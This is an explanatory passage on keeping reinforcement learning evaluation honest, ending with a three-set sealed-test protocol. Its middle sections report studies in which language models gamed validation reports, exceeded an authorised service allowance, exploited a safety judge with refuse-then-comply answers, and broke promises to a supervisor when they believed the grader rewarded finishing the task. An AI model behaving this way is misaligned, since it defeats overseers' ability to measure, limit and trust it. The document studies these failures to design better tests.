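When training concentrates on the tested scenarios, the score may be accurate for those scenarios but misleading about others. Evaluation stages carry this risk because they give the policy extra practice where it did badly and then test it there again. Suppose a driving policy practises at 100 tested junctions until it crosses them safely 99% of the time, but crosses other junctions safely only 90% of the time. If the tested junctions make up 2% of the junctions it meets in use, its overall rate is about 90.2%. Testing it for another million episodes at the same 100 junctions would still give a rate of about 99%. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends that researchers state which environments they use for training and which for evaluation, and ideally keep the two sets completely separate.

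New scenarios don't help if the evaluator is wrong. For example, a faulty Racetrack simulator might check for walls only in the cell where the car lands. A car moving three cells per step could then jump over a thin wall, and training would favour such jumps because they shorten the route. The policy would also score well on new maps, because the same faulty simulator would check its moves. To find the fault, a tester would have to check the car's whole path. A learned evaluator that trains alongside the policy needs an outside check for the same reason.

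### Evidence from language models

Much of the recent evidence on this problem comes from language models. A language model trained with reinforcement learning is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. An automated grader often provides the reward, so the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Verma describes a training run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

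In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) measured such problems by training a small language model to use software tools and checking its work separately from its reward. In a software repair task, the reward depended on validation reports, and training raised the reported score almost to its maximum while actual repair fell. In another task, the model could do more work by using an outside service beyond its authorised allowance. The reward measured the work accurately but ignored the allowance. Such violations could increase the reward in only a quarter of the training tasks, but after 128 updates, in 97.9% of attempts, the model committed a violation that earned more reward than any permitted strategy. A final test that used only the training reward would have missed both problems.

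Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied what happens when an automated safety judge provides the reward. Jev is a commercial program that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. The researchers used it to train two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and checked it in four stages:

1. Before training, they fixed the questions for the judge and chose a confidence threshold of 0.93. A verdict above the threshold needs no second opinion.
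2. They compared the judge with human labels on existing responses. In one dataset, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Its confident errors were therefore all of the kind that a policy could exploit.
3. They trained the models with the judge's score as the reward. Two other judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, measured how many harmful responses the training judge confidently passed. These reference judges never influenced the reward.
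4. Two people labelled 200 responses from the end of training.

The table shows what share of all responses to harmful prompts were harmful but confidently passed, early and late in training. The last column gives the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, for the two main training runs on Llama. This success rate was 28.7% before training.

| Reward | Change according to Qwen3Guard | Change according to gpt-oss-120b | HarmBench after training |
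|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Fell in all 11 runs, significantly in 7 | Fell in 10 of 11 runs | 4.0% and 15.3% |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | Rose by 1.5 and 1.7 points | Rose in both runs | 16.3% and 16.7% |
| Probability from another judge, WildGuard | Little change in either run | Rose in both runs, significantly in one | 4.0% and 6.3% |

In the main run with Jev's probability, the share fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, so using a judge as the reward does not always lead the policy to exploit the judge's errors. The yes-or-no reward did lead the policy to exploit them. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would probably have accepted the policy trained with that reward, because attacks still succeeded less often than before training.

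The WildGuard runs show why a second reference judge can help. In one run, the share rose from 0.95% to 2.01% by gpt-oss-120b's labels but changed little by Qwen3Guard's. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had requested. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe.

But another judge may make the same errors, so it is not necessarily an independent measure. Two other safety classifiers each missed about half of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had missed, while independent errors would have produced about three shared misses. In the human audit, people labelled ten of the responses that Jev had confidently passed as harmful, and even the strongest judges caught only one of them. The reference judges also wrongly flagged responses as harmful. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had flagged, people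 considered only 13.3% harmful.

The human labels are uncertain because the two annotators often disagreed. Nobody audited the WildGuard runs, so we don't know whether people would confirm the rise measured with gpt-oss-120b. Lee and colleagues fixed in advance only the rule for choosing the threshold. They based the other pass criteria on their results, so those criteria still need a test on new judges and models.

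A policy can also learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

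| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty thus depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also checked the method on a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. Invented beliefs about the grader's preferred coding style shifted this model's use of that style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

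All the o3 results come from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short. The method also depends on the wording of the documents, so finding no effect in another model would not prove that the model ignores its grader. But the results show why a final test needs more than new scenarios. If the late version believed that a test rewarded honesty, it could look much more honest there than it is elsewhere.

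### The case for testing during training anyway

The main reply to these concerns is that faults found only after training can take a lot of work to fix. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of their study, Højmark and colleagues expect models to seek the grader's approval more as companies scale up reinforcement learning and models better understand their own situation. They recommend auditing checkpoints for this during training, not only after deployment. Early results can also lead to a better policy. Shen added a penalty for any violation to the training reward and tested the policies on 32 new tasks. The policy trained with the penalty finished safely in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% without it, and both policies did all the required work.

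Developers can test a policy during training and still run an impartial final test. They can use one set of scenarios as often as they like to choose, steer and correct the policy, then use a different set that they have never seen to get a fair estimate of how well the final policy performs.

Developers cannot train on the scenarios they reserve for the final test. This matters little in a simulator, but it can be a serious loss when each scenario requires a physical trial or an expert's judgement. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes SIREN, which splits the available test cases in many different ways, each time using separate cases for selection and for the final estimate, and combines the results. But if different splits select different candidates, the combined result describes the selection procedure more than any one policy.

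Training and test scenarios can also share omissions, even when they are separate. If one program generates both sets and never includes a wet road, the final test will not show how the car handles one. People who did not write the training scenarios should therefore choose the conditions for the final test.

### A working protocol

The protocol uses three sets of scenarios:

| | Training scenarios | In-loop evaluation scenarios | Sealed final test |
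|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Learning | Finding faults, steering training and choosing a checkpoint | Estimating the finished policy's performance |
| Who has access | Developers | Developers | Independent testers only |
| When to use it | Throughout training | At scheduled tests | Once, after training |
| What it measures | The training reward | The real aim and any safety limits | The real aim and safety limits, checked by separate means |

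For Racetrack, the final testers could use new maps and their own program to check the car's whole path for collisions. For a language model, they could use human reviewers, or a judge model that was not used in training and that they have compared with human labels.

The work then proceeds in this order:

1. Before training, the independent testers write the final test. They fix its scenarios, measure, number of episodes and pass mark, and store it where the developers cannot read it.
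2. The testers check that the final scenarios do not repeat or closely resemble those in the other two sets.
3. The developers train the policy, using new random draws for each in-loop test where possible. They can change the policy in response to any of the results.
4. The developers freeze one policy, together with any shield or other software that will run with it.
5. The testers run the final test once and report every episode, including crashes and timeouts, with a confidence interval.

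If the policy fails, the testers can give the developers the full results to help them fix it, but the revised policy must then pass a new sealed test. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets for this purpose and reusing each old one for validation. Alternatively, the testers can reveal only that the policy failed and allow another attempt on the same test, but they must have divided the permitted error among the attempts in advance.

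Any of the following makes the final test void:

- The developers saw the sealed scenarios, or detailed results from them, before freezing the policy.
- The final scenarios, or close copies of them, appeared in training or in-loop evaluation.
- Someone changed the measure, the number of episodes or the pass mark after seeing results.
- The testers ran the test several times and reported only the best result.
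- Someone changed the policy or its shield after the test, so the result describes a different system.

A final test that uses the training reward or the training judge as its measure is only partly independent of training. It can still show that a high score carries over to new scenarios, but it cannot show that the score measures the right thing.
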